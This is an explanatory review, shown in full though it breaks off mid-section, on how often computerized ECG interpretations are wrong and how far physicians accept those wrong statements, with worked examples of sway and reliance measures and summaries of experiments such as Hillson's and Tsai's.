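# Physicians accepting incorrect computerized electrocardiogram interpretations

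## The printed diagnosis and what it means to accept a wrong one

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, usually from 12 viewpoints called leads. A nurse or technician attaches electrodes to the patient's limbs and chest, and a few seconds later the machine produces a sheet of traces. Most machines now also print a diagnosis on the sheet, called the computer statement, which is a line or two such as "normal sinus rhythm" or "acute myocardial infarction". Software writes this statement before any physician has seen the tracing, and a physician then has to check it. Some statements are wrong, and physicians do not always correct them.

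On an electrocardiogram, every normal heartbeat produces roughly the same pattern. It begins with the P wave, a small bump that appears as the electrical signal crosses the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows as the signal activates the ventricles, which do the main pumping. The line then stays roughly flat through the ST segment and rises in the T wave as the ventricles recover. An ST segment well above the baseline can mean that a coronary artery is blocked and the heart muscle it supplies is dying. Physicians call a heart attack with this sign a STEMI, and it is the usual reason for reopening an artery as an emergency. The QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, covers both the activation and recovery of the ventricles. A long QT interval is associated with a higher risk of dangerous heart rhythms.

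In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver without organised activity, so the P waves vanish and the QRS complexes arrive at irregular intervals. Physicians often prescribe anticoagulants for AF to prevent stroke, but these drugs can cause bleeding, so a false diagnosis and a missed one can both harm the patient. Much of the difficulty for software is in detecting the small P wave. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* on 1,524 ECGs with inappropriate computer statements that a Japanese task force collected. They name P-wave recognition as a primary factor in accuracy and add that even experts sometimes find P waves hard to recognise.

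### From recording to final report

The machine filters the signal, finds the beats, locates the start and end of each wave, measures the waves and turns the measurements into a diagnosis. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society, describes this sequence. The treating physician usually sees the result first. The American Heart Association recommends that a physician interpret the ECG of an adult with chest pain within 10 minutes, according to *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023). A cardiologist often reads the same tracing later and signs the final report.

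Overreading is when a physician reviews an ECG and its computer statement, then confirms or changes the statement. The treating physician's quick look and the cardiologist's later review both count as overreading. A cardiologist who strikes out a false "atrial fibrillation" the next morning corrects the record, but the treating physician may already have acted on the diagnosis.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the preliminary and final reports of 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023 at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The 104 physicians who reviewed them changed 31.3% of the reports. Where the software had printed "anterior infarct", they deleted the term from 44.6% of reports. The 68.7% left unchanged are hard to interpret because the study had no independent expert diagnosis or clinical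 finding against which to score either the software or the physicians. An unchanged report may be correct, or it may contain an error that the physician accepted.

Physicians altered 42.2% of reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, though the fall was not smooth. Chiu and colleagues suggest better software as a likely reason, and newer versions of the program were associated with fewer changes. But the rate would also have fallen if physicians had become more willing to let the program's statements stand, and counts of edits cannot distinguish between these explanations.

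### Scoring a diagnosis against a reference

Three measures describe how well a program performs against a reference reading. *Performance of the imPulse device for the detection of atrial fibrillation* reports counts that can be used to calculate them. The imPulse is a separate AF detector, not the software inside a 12-lead machine, but the calculations are the same. The investigators tested it on 199 people in hospital, using the 12-lead ECG as the reference.

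| | Reference: AF | Reference: no AF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device positive for AF | 33 | 16 | 49 |
| Device negative for AF | 8 | 142 | 150 |
| Total | 41 | 158 | 199 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device detects, here 33 of 41 (80.5%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the device correctly classifies as not having it, here 142 of 158 (89.9%). Positive predictive value is the share of the device's positive results that are correct, here 33 of 49 (67.3%).

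For a physician holding a sheet that reads "atrial fibrillation" (AF), the positive predictive value matters most, because she wants to know whether to believe a positive call. That value depends heavily on how common AF is among the people tested. In the imPulse study, about one person in five had AF. If the device had the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where one in twenty has AF, it would correctly flag about 40 of every 1,000 people and wrongly flag about 96, so its positive predictive value would drop to roughly 30%.

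Designers can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The counts above include the device's "possible AF" output as positive. When the investigators counted it as negative, sensitivity fell to 63.4% and specificity rose to 98.1%. Broader criteria give physicians more false alarms to catch, and Katoh and colleagues suspect that developers of ECG programs sometimes set their criteria a little broad for fear of missing something serious.

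All three measures are limited by the weaknesses of the reference standard. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of the literature from 1966 to 2002, found that cardiologists disagreed substantially when reading ECGs, which is why many studies use a consensus panel instead of a single expert.

### Acceptance and sway

Acceptance means that a physician's final reading agrees with the computer statement. The term refers only to the reading recorded in the chart, not to how the physician reached it.

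In an invented but realistic case, a resident (a physician still in training) picks up a tracing with the printed interpretation "atrial fibrillation". The rhythm is in fact normal, but frequent premature beats make it irregular and the P waves are small. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish primary care study, found premature beats in about half of its cases. The resident writes "AF" in the chart, as she would have done if the printed interpretation had been hidden.

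The physician accepted a wrong printed diagnosis, but she made the error independently of the printout. Such errors are fairly common. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* reports that reviewers who compared physicians with expert readers found frequent errors across all specialties and levels of training.

If the patient does have atrial fibrillation, the same chart entry is correct, and the physician's agreement with the computer is justified. Any count of acceptance that does not separate correct interpretations from incorrect ones will include many of these cases.

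A different resident reads an ECG with a normal rhythm. With the printed interpretation covered, she would have seen the P waves and said so, but with "atrial fibrillation" in front of her, she writes "AF". Only in this case has the computer's statement changed the outcome. This part of acceptance is called sway. It is the rate at which physicians' readings agree with the statement when they can see it, minus the rate when it is hidden.

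A single chart can't show sway, because a physician can read a tracing for the first time only once, either with the print or without it. Measuring sway requires comparing groups, or two readings by the same person. Suppose 30 of 100 residents call the invented tracing AF without the print, and 65 of 100 similar residents call it AF with the wrong statement in view. Acceptance of the wrong statement is 65%, of which independent error accounts for 30 percentage points and sway for 35. A report that gave only the 65% would attribute nearly twice as many errors to the print as it caused.

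A strong association between software errors and physician errors does not by itself show that the software misled the physicians. In *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, a study of 196 physicians, the odds of misreading AF were far higher when the automated reading was wrong (odds ratio 32.3). The software's influence may well explain some of this association. But electrical noise and paced rhythms also raised the odds of error, and a tracing that is hard for software to interpret can be hard for a physician for the same reasons.

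Research on how people use AI has related terms, but their definitions vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the first resident over-relied on the printed diagnosis even though it made no difference to her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a stricter definition, which requires that the person started with the right answer and switched after seeing wrong advice. If the person's first answer already matches the advice, one can infer nothing about reliance.

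Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into a formula. They define the reliance level as

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

where $y^{AI}$ is the software's recommendation, $y^{H}$ is what the person would have said alone, and $a$ is the final decision. In words, it is the probability of going with the software among cases where the two differ. In the invented experiment 70 of 100 residents would have differed from the print, and it moved 35 of them, so $\gamma$ is 50%. (This assumes that seeing "atrial fibrillation" drove none of the other 30 away from AF.) Sway and $\gamma$ answer different questions. Sway gives the number of extra wrong readings per hundred, which is what matters to patients, while $\gamma$ describes how readily a physician who disagrees gives way.

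Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who follows whichever source is more likely to be right given the available information. They count a person as over-reliant only when $\gamma$ exceeds that decision-maker's level. A resident who is unsure of a rhythm, and who knows that the program usually gets this one right, may do well to defer to it, even though she will sometimes make an error by following it. Being swayed by a wrong interpretation is therefore a measurable harm, but it does not by itself prove that the physician was careless.

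Automation bias is a proposed cause of physicians accepting incorrect interpretations. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in the systematic review *Automation bias*, describe it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. For ECGs, a narrower definition is more useful, namely following the computer's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* emphasizes that clinicians accept the guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it. A physician who measures the intervals, considers the printed interpretation and still reaches the wrong conclusion has been swayed by the printout, but she has not skipped the check.

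### Errors of commission and omission

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes the usual division of errors caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

Katoh and colleagues describe a 37-year-old man without symptoms who had an ECG at an employment check-up. The machine printed "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall", but the likely explanation was a harmless combination of low R waves (the upward part of the QRS complex) in some chest leads and a slight ST elevation that can be a normal variant in young people. A physician who rushed such a man to a cardiologist because of the printout would commit an error of commission. The task force reports that such false alarms do lead to unnecessary urgent consultations.

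The same document also describes errors of omission, in which several patients' AF went untreated for years because the machine had printed "normal sinus rhythm". Their atrial activity was faint and their beats only slightly irregular. A related case shows that this can happen even when the printout reports an abnormality. A 71-year-old man had evident AF at a community check-up, but the software printed a mild conduction delay with an irregular but normal rhythm, and he was scheduled for follow-up in a year. Experts gathered these cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how many physicians would have missed the AF on an ECG without a printed interpretation.

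*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment outside cardiology that makes the missing comparison, between working with fallible software and working without it. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. Prescribing is a different task from reading a tracing, but a printed "normal" could plausibly have the same effect. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

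A single printout can lead a physician to make both kinds of error. She may focus on a doubtful "inferior infarct" and never measure a QT interval that the program did not flag.

### Why professional bodies ask for overreading

In the 2007 American statement, Kligfield and colleagues wrote that "all computer-based reports require physician overreading." Their reasons were that programs generally did less well than expert readers on individual diagnoses, and that different systems could measure the same ECG differently enough to change the diagnosis. They also pointed out that some faults arise before the software analyses the ECG. If a technician swaps two electrode cables, the tracing can show false signs of poor blood supply to the heart or hide real ones. A reviewing physician can often recognise the swap, especially with an earlier ECG to compare.

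*Computer-interpreted electrocardiograms* (Schläpfer and Wellens, 2017) also calls confirmation by an experienced reader essential, and Katoh and colleagues take the same position for Japan. *The computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2019) suggests combining computer and human analysis to make interpretation more accurate.

*Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* (2019) reports that the software's role has shifted from saving cardiologists' time to supporting diagnosis where no specialist is available. Less experienced physicians increasingly interpret ECGs and rely more on the printed text, which the manufacturers did not intend. The physician checking the printed diagnosis may therefore be the one who depends most on its being correct.

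The recommendation also assumes that the second reader judges independently, since she can catch only those mistakes of the first reader that she does not share. Of the 100 invented residents who never saw the printed diagnosis, 70 would have stopped the false AF diagnosis. With the printed diagnosis in view, 35 would have, although the training and the tracing were the same. The central question is whether overreading works as a safeguard in practice, with real physicians and real computer statements.

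## How rule-based programs read an ECG and how often they are wrong

Published estimates of how often computerized ECG interpretations are wrong range from about 2% to about 39% of ECGs. Differences between programs explain some of this range. Differences in which patients were studied, which reference reading was used and what counted as an error probably explain more.

### From the electrodes to the printed line

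A rule-based program measures the waves of an ECG and then applies written criteria to the measurements. Kors (1992) divides ECG programs into a measurement part and a diagnostic part. The criteria fill more than a hundred pages of GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), which covers a program on the market since 1980. Even the most careful criteria give a wrong diagnosis if the measurements are wrong, and measurements can go wrong in many places.

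The electrodes also pick up breathing, which makes the baseline drift slowly up and down, and trembling muscles and nearby power lines, which add a fast jitter. The machine converts the voltage into numbers, typically 500 a second, and filters out whatever is too slow or too fast to matter. Filtering at either end can distort the ECG. Kligfield and colleagues warn that an older kind of filter, which cut off everything below 0.5 cycles a second, steadied the baseline but could push the ST segment up or down, as a heart attack can. They ask that machines preserve frequencies up to 150 cycles a second in adults. If a technician lowers that limit to 40, the trace looks cleaner but the QRS complexes lose height, and any diagnosis that depends on their height becomes unreliable.

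ECG programs can miss the pulse from a pacemaker. The pulse usually lasts less than half a millisecond, while at 500 readings a second there are two milliseconds between readings, so it can fall between two readings and go unrecorded. Manufacturers therefore sample much faster at the input (GE went to 4,000 readings a second in 2001 and 75,000 in 2010), though modern pulses can also be too small to see on the tracing. If the program misses the pulse, it still detects the broad QRS complex that pacing often produces and will attribute it to a natural cause. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) shows the tracing of a 69-year-old man with a paced rhythm. The machine reported complete left bundle branch block (a failure of the electrical pathway to the left ventricle) and a suspected abnormal atrial rhythm.

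After cleaning the signal, the program looks for heartbeats. QRS complexes are tall and steep, so they are usually easy to find, although Kraik and colleagues mention tracings on which the machine counted T waves as QRS complexes and reported twice the actual heart rate. P waves are much harder to find. Farrell, Xue and Young describe part of GE's method in *Enhanced Rhythm Analysis for Resting ECG Using Spectral and Time-domain Techniques*. The program subtracts the larger waves from the signal and searches the remainder for atrial activity. If the subtraction is slightly off, it leaves a residue that can interfere with the search, and one of their improvements was to align the T waves better before subtracting them.

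A program that fails to detect P waves can misjudge a dangerous rhythm. In complete atrioventricular block, no signals pass from the atria to the ventricles, so the P waves and QRS complexes occur independently. Katoh and colleagues describe a 50-year-old woman who went to her family physician with dizziness. Her ventricles were beating 35 times a minute and the tracing showed complete block, but the machine printed "first degree atrio-ventricular block with bradycardia", which describes a slow pulse with only a delay in conduction. She later received a permanent pacemaker. Programs can also overstate the danger. In a 57-year-old man, Kraik and colleagues found that the machine correctly reported premature beats but mistook the normal pause after them for a more serious kind of block.

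To measure the waves, programs commonly build a representative beat for each lead. The program sets aside the premature beats, lines up the rest and takes the average or median voltage at each instant. This cancels out much of the random noise, and Kligfield and colleagues cite tests in which programs that measured an averaged beat gave steadier results than programs that measured every beat or a selected one. But if the baseline drifts or the beats are slightly misaligned, the representative beat will have the wrong height or width, and the measurements taken from it will be wrong too.

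The program next marks where each wave starts and stops. This is hard because the P wave begins and the T wave ends on gentle slopes. Katoh and colleagues name these two points as frequent sources of inaccurate measurement, which leads to false statements of "prolonged PR interval" (the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex) or "prolonged QT interval". Manufacturers also define the end of the T wave differently, so two machines can report different QT intervals for the same patient. Even an accurate measurement can look abnormal, because many of the accepted normal limits come from older machines that recorded one lead at a time. Modern programs can compare all the leads at once and take the earliest start and the latest end of a wave, which makes the intervals longer. Kligfield and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the limits for first-degree block, QRS duration and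 the QT interval needed to be redefined for this reason.

Only now do the diagnostic criteria come in. Left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, tends to make the QRS complexes taller, and a widely used rule (the Sokolow-Lyon criterion) adds two voltages together:

$$S_{V1} + \max(R_{V5}, R_{V6}) \geq 3.5\ \text{mV}.$$

Here $S_{V1}$ is the depth of the downward wave in chest lead V1, and $R_{V5}$ and $R_{V6}$ are the heights of the upward waves in two leads on the left side of the chest. A patient whose sum is 3.6 mV meets the criterion. If a badly set filter or a misplaced electrode lowers the sum by 0.2 mV, he no longer meets it, even though his heart hasn't changed. Kligfield and colleagues report that placing the V5 and V6 electrodes too low is a common mistake that alters these voltages.

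Signs of an old heart attack are just as easy to misread. Dead muscle produces no upward voltage, so the R wave over a scar shrinks or disappears and a downward Q wave takes its place. Katoh and colleagues found many examples in which the program had mistaken a small R wave in leads V1 and V2 for a Q wave and reported an anterior infarction. The program can also apply its rule correctly and still report an infarction in a healthy person if a technician has attached those two electrodes too high. According to Kligfield and colleagues, the R wave loses about 0.1 mV for each rib space the electrodes are moved up.

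Finally, the program puts its result into words. Manufacturers word their results differently, so De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia*, had to sort phrases such as "possibly acute", "probably recent" and "consider acute process" into common classes before comparing them. The choice of phrase can matter more than the finding. Some machines print "Brugada syndrome suspected" for a slight abnormality in V1 or V2. That syndrome carries a risk of sudden death, and Katoh and colleagues report that people who get this result see specialists unnecessarily. A similar tracing may instead be labelled "RSR′ pattern", which only describes its shape.

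Often no one can say for certain at which step an error arose. GE publishes its criteria, but Katoh and colleagues complain that many detailed algorithms remain undisclosed, and they present their explanations of individual cases as assumptions.

### Accuracy figures from 1991 to 2025

*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 ECGs. The investigators had established each patient's diagnosis from clinical evidence other than the ECG. The patients included 382 controls, and the rest had thickened ventricles, infarctions or both. The median program classified 69.7% of the cases correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3%. The programs detected a median of 58.8% of inferior infarctions (those in the lower wall of the heart), and the cardiologists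 71.7%. For left ventricular hypertrophy, the medians were 56.6% for the programs and 63.9% for the cardiologists.

The abstract also gives medians of 91.3% and 96.0% for ECGs "correctly classified". These can hardly be overall figures, because the total accuracy in the same abstract is much lower. They probably describe only the controls. Corabian (2002) supports this reading in *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, a review for the health authorities of Alberta. She reports that the programs in that study confirmed normality in 86.3% to 97.1% of controls and the cardiologists in 92.7% to 97.6%.

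Corabian adds that two of the nine programs classified the measurements statistically instead of using rules. Their median accuracy was 76.6%, about the same as the cardiologists', while the rule-based programs' was 69.3%. She also cautions that the investigators left out poor-quality ECGs and those with major conduction defects, that they did not choose the cases at random, and that the cardiologists knew the make-up of the collection. The study therefore tested programs on the shape of the waves in fairly clean recordings and has little bearing on artefacts, pacing or rhythm.

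*Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm* (Poon, Okin and Kligfield, 2005) examined 4,297 consecutive ECGs at a New York university hospital. Cardiologists revised the computer's rhythm statement on 565 of them, or 13.2%. Nearly half of the revised statements were for patients with pacemakers. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), the study hospital, reported that 258 of the 343 patients with pacemakers had a statement that needed revision, and that the manufacturer was redesigning its hardware and software in response. Without the paced tracings, the revision rate fell to 7.8%, split almost evenly between errors in the main rhythm and errors about extra beats. The program rarely failed to recognise a normal rhythm, but it printed "sinus rhythm" on 9.9% of the tracings that showed some other rhythm.

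*Common errors in computer electrocardiogram interpretation* (Guglin and Thatai, 2006) compared computer and human readings of 2,072 ECGs and found significant disagreement in 9.9% of all the ECGs and 15.9% of the abnormal ones. Kraik and colleagues, who summarise the study, report 206 misread tracings, which is 9.9% of 2,072 and 15.9% of about 1,300, so the same errors seem to account for both percentages.

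The lowest estimate comes from Japan. To get a figure for the general population, Katoh and colleagues examined 50,000 consecutive check-up ECGs that a physician had already overread. They judged 1,108 (2.2%) of the computer statements inappropriate. False reports of infarction made up 29.3% of these, and missed ST and T wave changes another 13.6%.

Kraik and colleagues reported the highest error rate, with about 39% of computer statements incorrect. They recorded ECGs from 526 adults in Poland who had reported cardiovascular complaints, all on one model of machine. Specially trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists who could not see the computer statements verified the readings.

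The counts behind that figure do not quite add up. The paper reports 319 correct and 208 incorrect statements, which makes 527 ECGs from 526 patients, but it classifies only 193 of the incorrect ones by type of error and does not account for the other 15. The misread share is therefore between 37% (193 of 526) and 40%, a small difference. The percentages for types of error could mislead a reader more seriously, because they are shares of the 193 misread ECGs rather than of all patients. The machine falsely reported signs of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) on 31 tracings, which is 16% of the 193 but 6% of all patients, although the paper's discussion at one point gives the figure as 16% of patients. The abstract also puts false reports of arrhythmia at 28% of the misread cases, but the results table lists 41 tracings, or 21.2%.

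### Why 9.9% and 39% can both be true

| Study | ECGs | Reference reading | Counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willems and colleagues | 1,220 selected cases | Clinical diagnosis made without the ECG | Wrong diagnostic class | 30.3% (median program) |
| Poon and colleagues | 4,297 consecutive, university hospital | Overreading by cardiologists | Rhythm statement revised | 13.2% |
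| Guglin and Thatai | 2,072 | Human reading | Significant disagreement | 9.9% |
| Katoh and colleagues | 50,000 consecutive check-ups | Overreading | Inappropriate diagnosis | 2.2% |
| Kraik and colleagues | 526 adults with complaints | Students, then two cardiologists blinded to the statement | Any false or missed finding | About 39% |

Guglin and Thatai counted significant disagreements, while Kraik and colleagues counted any finding the machine wrongly added or left out, including a slow pulse, a first-degree block or an unusual electrical axis. An ECG can have several such findings, and one mistake is enough for it to count as misread. If a program makes five judgements about each tracing, gets each right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, 23% of the tracings will contain at least one error. In the Polish study, 30 tracings had both a false finding and a missed one.

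This cannot be the whole explanation, because trivial categories such as axis and voltage accounted for only seven errors. Most of the others involved ischaemia, conduction and rhythm. These categories also include findings that make no difference to the patient, and the paper does not report how many of the errors would have affected treatment.

The mix of patients affects the error rate at least as much. Programs do well on normal tracings, so a clinic that sees mostly healthy people will record few errors. A program that misreads 2% of normal ECGs and 20% of abnormal ones would have an error rate of 3.8% at a check-up centre where one tracing in ten is abnormal, and 16.4% on a ward where eight in ten are. The Polish patients had come with complaints, and more than half were 60 or older. The machine misread 46% of the ECGs in that older group and 32% in those under 60.

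Accuracy also varies between programs. De Bie and colleagues played 2,123 ECGs, none from patients with pacemakers, into machines from seven manufacturers. The lead author worked for one of the manufacturers, though the paper identifies the programs only by letter. At least one program disagreed with the others about the rhythm on 16.3% of the tracings. False-positive rates for abnormal rhythms ranged from 2.1% to 5.5%. For the rarer abnormal rhythms, excluding atrial fibrillation and flutter, the most sensitive program missed 30.5% and the least sensitive 55.9%. A twofold difference between programs is substantial, but far too small to explain the gap between 2.2% and 39%.

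Physicians who accept a program's errors can also affect its measured accuracy, because physicians supply the reference readings. Poon and colleagues had one cardiologist overread each tracing, and a second reviewed only those on which the first had disagreed with the program. If the first cardiologist accepted a wrong statement, nobody checked it again and it counted as correct. The Japanese check-up figure also relies on overreading and may have the same weakness. A larger sample doesn't fix this. Farrell and colleagues tested their rhythm program on 69,957 ECGs with confirmed interpretations, but if the physicians who confirmed them saw a computer statement, as they normally do, any errors they accepted became part of the reference readings.

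Blinding removes that bias, which is the main strength of the Polish study, but it also introduces another kind of disagreement. A cardiologist who sees the computer statement may let a borderline finding stand, while one who reads the ECG without the statement may not mention the finding, and the study will then record a false positive. Rates based on overreading therefore probably underestimate error, and a blinded comparison that counts every difference probably overestimates harmful error. Physicians' edits at Cedars-Sinai similarly mix corrections with preferences.

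None of these figures is the error rate of ECG software in 2026. The 1991 programs are outdated, manufacturers have since changed the pacemaker detection that failed so often in New York, and Kraik and colleagues tested only one machine. The most useful lesson for a physician is that the software errs more often with older patients and with tracings that show more abnormalities, the same cases in which her own reading is most likely to be uncertain.

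### When the experts disagree

All of this assumes that a correct answer exists. Corabian sorts ECG diagnoses by what could confirm them. A scan, a catheter study or an autopsy can show whether a patient has a thickened ventricle or an old infarction. Physicians diagnose a bundle branch block or an irregular rhythm from the ECG itself, so the reference is usually a human reading. Descriptive remarks such as "non-specific ST-T changes" usually have no outside check.

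Whether an ECG reading counts as correct can depend on the reference standard. Willems and colleagues scored their cardiologists against the patients' clinical diagnoses, and the median cardiologist was wrong in almost a quarter of cases. Had the investigators used one cardiologist's readings as the standard, she would have scored 100% by definition, and a program that correctly identified an infarction she had missed would have been marked wrong. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 patients with acute myocardial infarction, of whom 30,759 had a normal first ECG. A program that printed "normal" for one of these patients would have described the tracing correctly but dangerously misled the physician about the patient's condition.

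De Bie and colleagues asked three experienced cardiologists to review tracings on which the seven programs disagreed about a possible acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies in which the heart muscle suddenly loses blood supply. The cardiologists had to decide whether a technician should fetch a physician at once or let the ECG wait, perhaps for hours. On ten tracings, the majority wanted a physician fetched immediately, but at least one program had printed "normal ECG" or something close to it. Six of the ten showed a slight ST elevation in the leads that cover the bottom of the heart, too small to meet the formal criteria for STEMI.

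Calling those six ECGs "normal" was an error when judged by the majority vote. Under the STEMI criteria, the program was right not to report a STEMI, though "normal" means more than the absence of a STEMI. The statement can't be checked against the patients' actual conditions because the study did not include their symptoms or other test results. The majority vote is also an uncertain standard. Across the whole set, the most cautious cardiologist called for a prompt review about twice as often as the least cautious, even though the two worked in the same department. The investigators attributed the difference to personal caution or other factors apart from skill and experience. With a different panel, some of the program's statements that were counted as errors would have been counted as correct.

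Cardiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. In the 1991 study, each cardiologist read 125 of the ECGs twice, and Corabian reports that the two diagnoses matched in 76.8% to 90.4% of cases, depending on the cardiologist. A program could therefore disagree with a cardiologist on a tenth of similar ECGs and still match her diagnoses at least as often as she matches her own.

Some errors are clear despite that uncertainty. The woman whose heart was beating 35 times a minute had a complete block that Katoh and colleagues call apparent on the tracing, and whether a patient has a pacemaker is a matter of fact. A physician who accepts "first-degree block" for her tracing, or "left bundle branch block" for a paced rhythm, has accepted a wrong statement by any standard. But a physician who accepts "normal" on one of the six tracings with slight ST elevation may only have agreed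 with one cardiologist and disagreed with two others. An experiment that shows physicians wrong statements has to use tracings whose interpretation is undisputed, or it will count some defensible readings as mistakes.

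## Experiments that show physicians wrong statements

The Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* searched patient records for ECGs on which the software had wrongly reported AF or atrial flutter (a related rhythm in which the atria beat very fast but regularly). It found the physician's own interpretation for 77 of these ECGs, and the physician had accepted the wrong statement in 36 of them (47%). The records don't show how many of these 36 errors physicians would have made without the software's statement, because nobody read the same ECGs with it hidden.

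Experiments can supply the missing comparison by having some physicians read an ECG with an incorrect computer statement and others read the same ECG without it. Researchers use an ECG whose correct reading is known. The incorrect statement is called a planted wrong statement, whether the researchers invented it or selected it from real output.

The experiment only works if the statement is wrong. When a correct statement raises agreement, researchers can't distinguish physicians who copied it from those who checked it and found it sound. Researchers also have to count the same mistake in both groups. If the planted statement is "atrial fibrillation", they have to count how many physicians in each group wrote "atrial fibrillation", rather than all wrong answers.

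### Who sees the statement, and when

In a parallel-group trial, researchers randomly assign physicians to a group that sees the statements or a group that doesn't. Each physician reads each tracing once, so nobody can remember an earlier answer. But because the groups contain different people, if one happens to have better readers, their skill will look like an effect of the statements. In a group of 20, each physician accounts for 5 percentage points of the group's result.

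A crossover trial reduces this problem by having every physician read some ECGs with statements and some without. The researchers prepare two sets of equal difficulty. One group gets statements only with the first set and the other group only with the second, so each ECG is read with and without a statement, but by different physicians. A weak reader now lowers the results in both conditions. But the first condition can affect the second. A physician who has caught a wrong statement may distrust the software for the rest of the session, and if everyone starts with the ECGs without statements, practice or fatigue can be mistaken for an effect of the statements.

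Neither design can show whether a particular physician changed her mind, because that requires recording her answer before and after she sees the statement. *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983) used this before-and-after design with nine readers and 180 patients whose diagnoses were based on evidence other than the ECG. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, the same 30 fellows (physicians in specialist training) read 100 ECGs first without and then with statements, and half of the single statements were deliberately wrong.

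Goddard (2012) systematically reviewed such experiments in her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. She calls a switch from a right answer to a wrong one a "negative consultation" and considers it the clearest measure of automation bias. In four studies of other kinds of clinical software and information systems, she found such switches in 6% to 11% of cases. Those percentages are not comparable with sway, because they include cases in which the software gave good advice. The design also has drawbacks. Physicians can change their answers just because they look at a tracing again, and they may defend an answer they have already given. In a clinic, they usually see the computer's interpretation before they form an opinion.

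In a single-case experiment, many physicians read the same ECG. This takes each physician a few minutes, so researchers can recruit more people and ask about treatment as well as diagnosis. Adding physicians makes the result for that ECG more precise, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a different one.

### Hillson and colleagues: three wrong statements

*The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) describes a parallel-group trial with 40 family physicians and general internists from clinics in or near Minneapolis and St. Paul. Each physician read ten short written cases, each with an ECG, and gave a diagnosis. Half of the physicians received the ECGs with computer statements. They spent 25% less time on interpretation than the others, and the statements helped them overall.

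Two of the ECGs carried a wrong statement about the rhythm, and only 24% and 10% of the physicians who saw these statements corrected them. These percentages reflect how often physicians accepted the statements, but they are not strong evidence that the statements misled them, because the group without statements made many of the same mistakes. Goddard gives the counts for both groups, and for a third misleading statement in the same trial.

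| Wrong statement | Agreed when it was shown | Agreed when it was hidden | Sway | Estimated share of dissenters who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 of 21 | 8 of 19 | 34 points | 59% |
| Second | 19 of 21 | 15 of 19 | 12 points | 55% |
| Third | 20 of 21 | 17 of 19 | 6 points | 55% |

The first incorrect statement raised the share of physicians who made the error from 42% to 76%. Only 10% of physicians corrected the second statement, but 79% of those who never saw it gave the same wrong answer, so most of those who accepted it would have made the error anyway. Only the difference for the first statement was statistically significant.

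A statement can't sway physicians who would have agreed with it anyway, so when 17 of 19 make the mistake without seeing it, sway cannot exceed about 11 points. The last column of the table therefore divides the sway by the share of physicians who disagreed with the statement when it was hidden. This is the reliance level $\gamma$ of Guo and colleagues, assuming that the two groups were alike and that seeing the statement drove nobody away from it. By this measure, the three statements were about equally persuasive, and a little over half of the physicians who would otherwise have disagreed with a statement accepted it.

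That regularity may be partly luck, because only two physicians in the hidden group disagreed with the third statement and only four with the second. Even for the first statement, a rough 95% confidence interval for the sway runs from 5 to 63 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that a wrong statement can mislead primary care physicians, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how often.

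The time saved doesn't show whether the physicians skipped their own check, because they could read faster either by copying the computer's interpretation or by using it to find the right part of the tracing. The 25% saving covers both correct and wrong statements.

### Tsai and colleagues: when the percentages exceed 100

Tsai and colleagues published a randomized crossover trial in 2003 in which 30 internal medicine residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with computer statements and one without. Two cardiologists read the same ECGs and decided which statements were wrong. The residents agreed with the wrong statements 67.7% of the time when they could see them and 34.6% when they could not, a difference of 33.1 percentage points.

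The effect on accuracy seems much weaker. On the same material, residents were correct 56.7% of the time without the wrong statements and 48.3% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.131).

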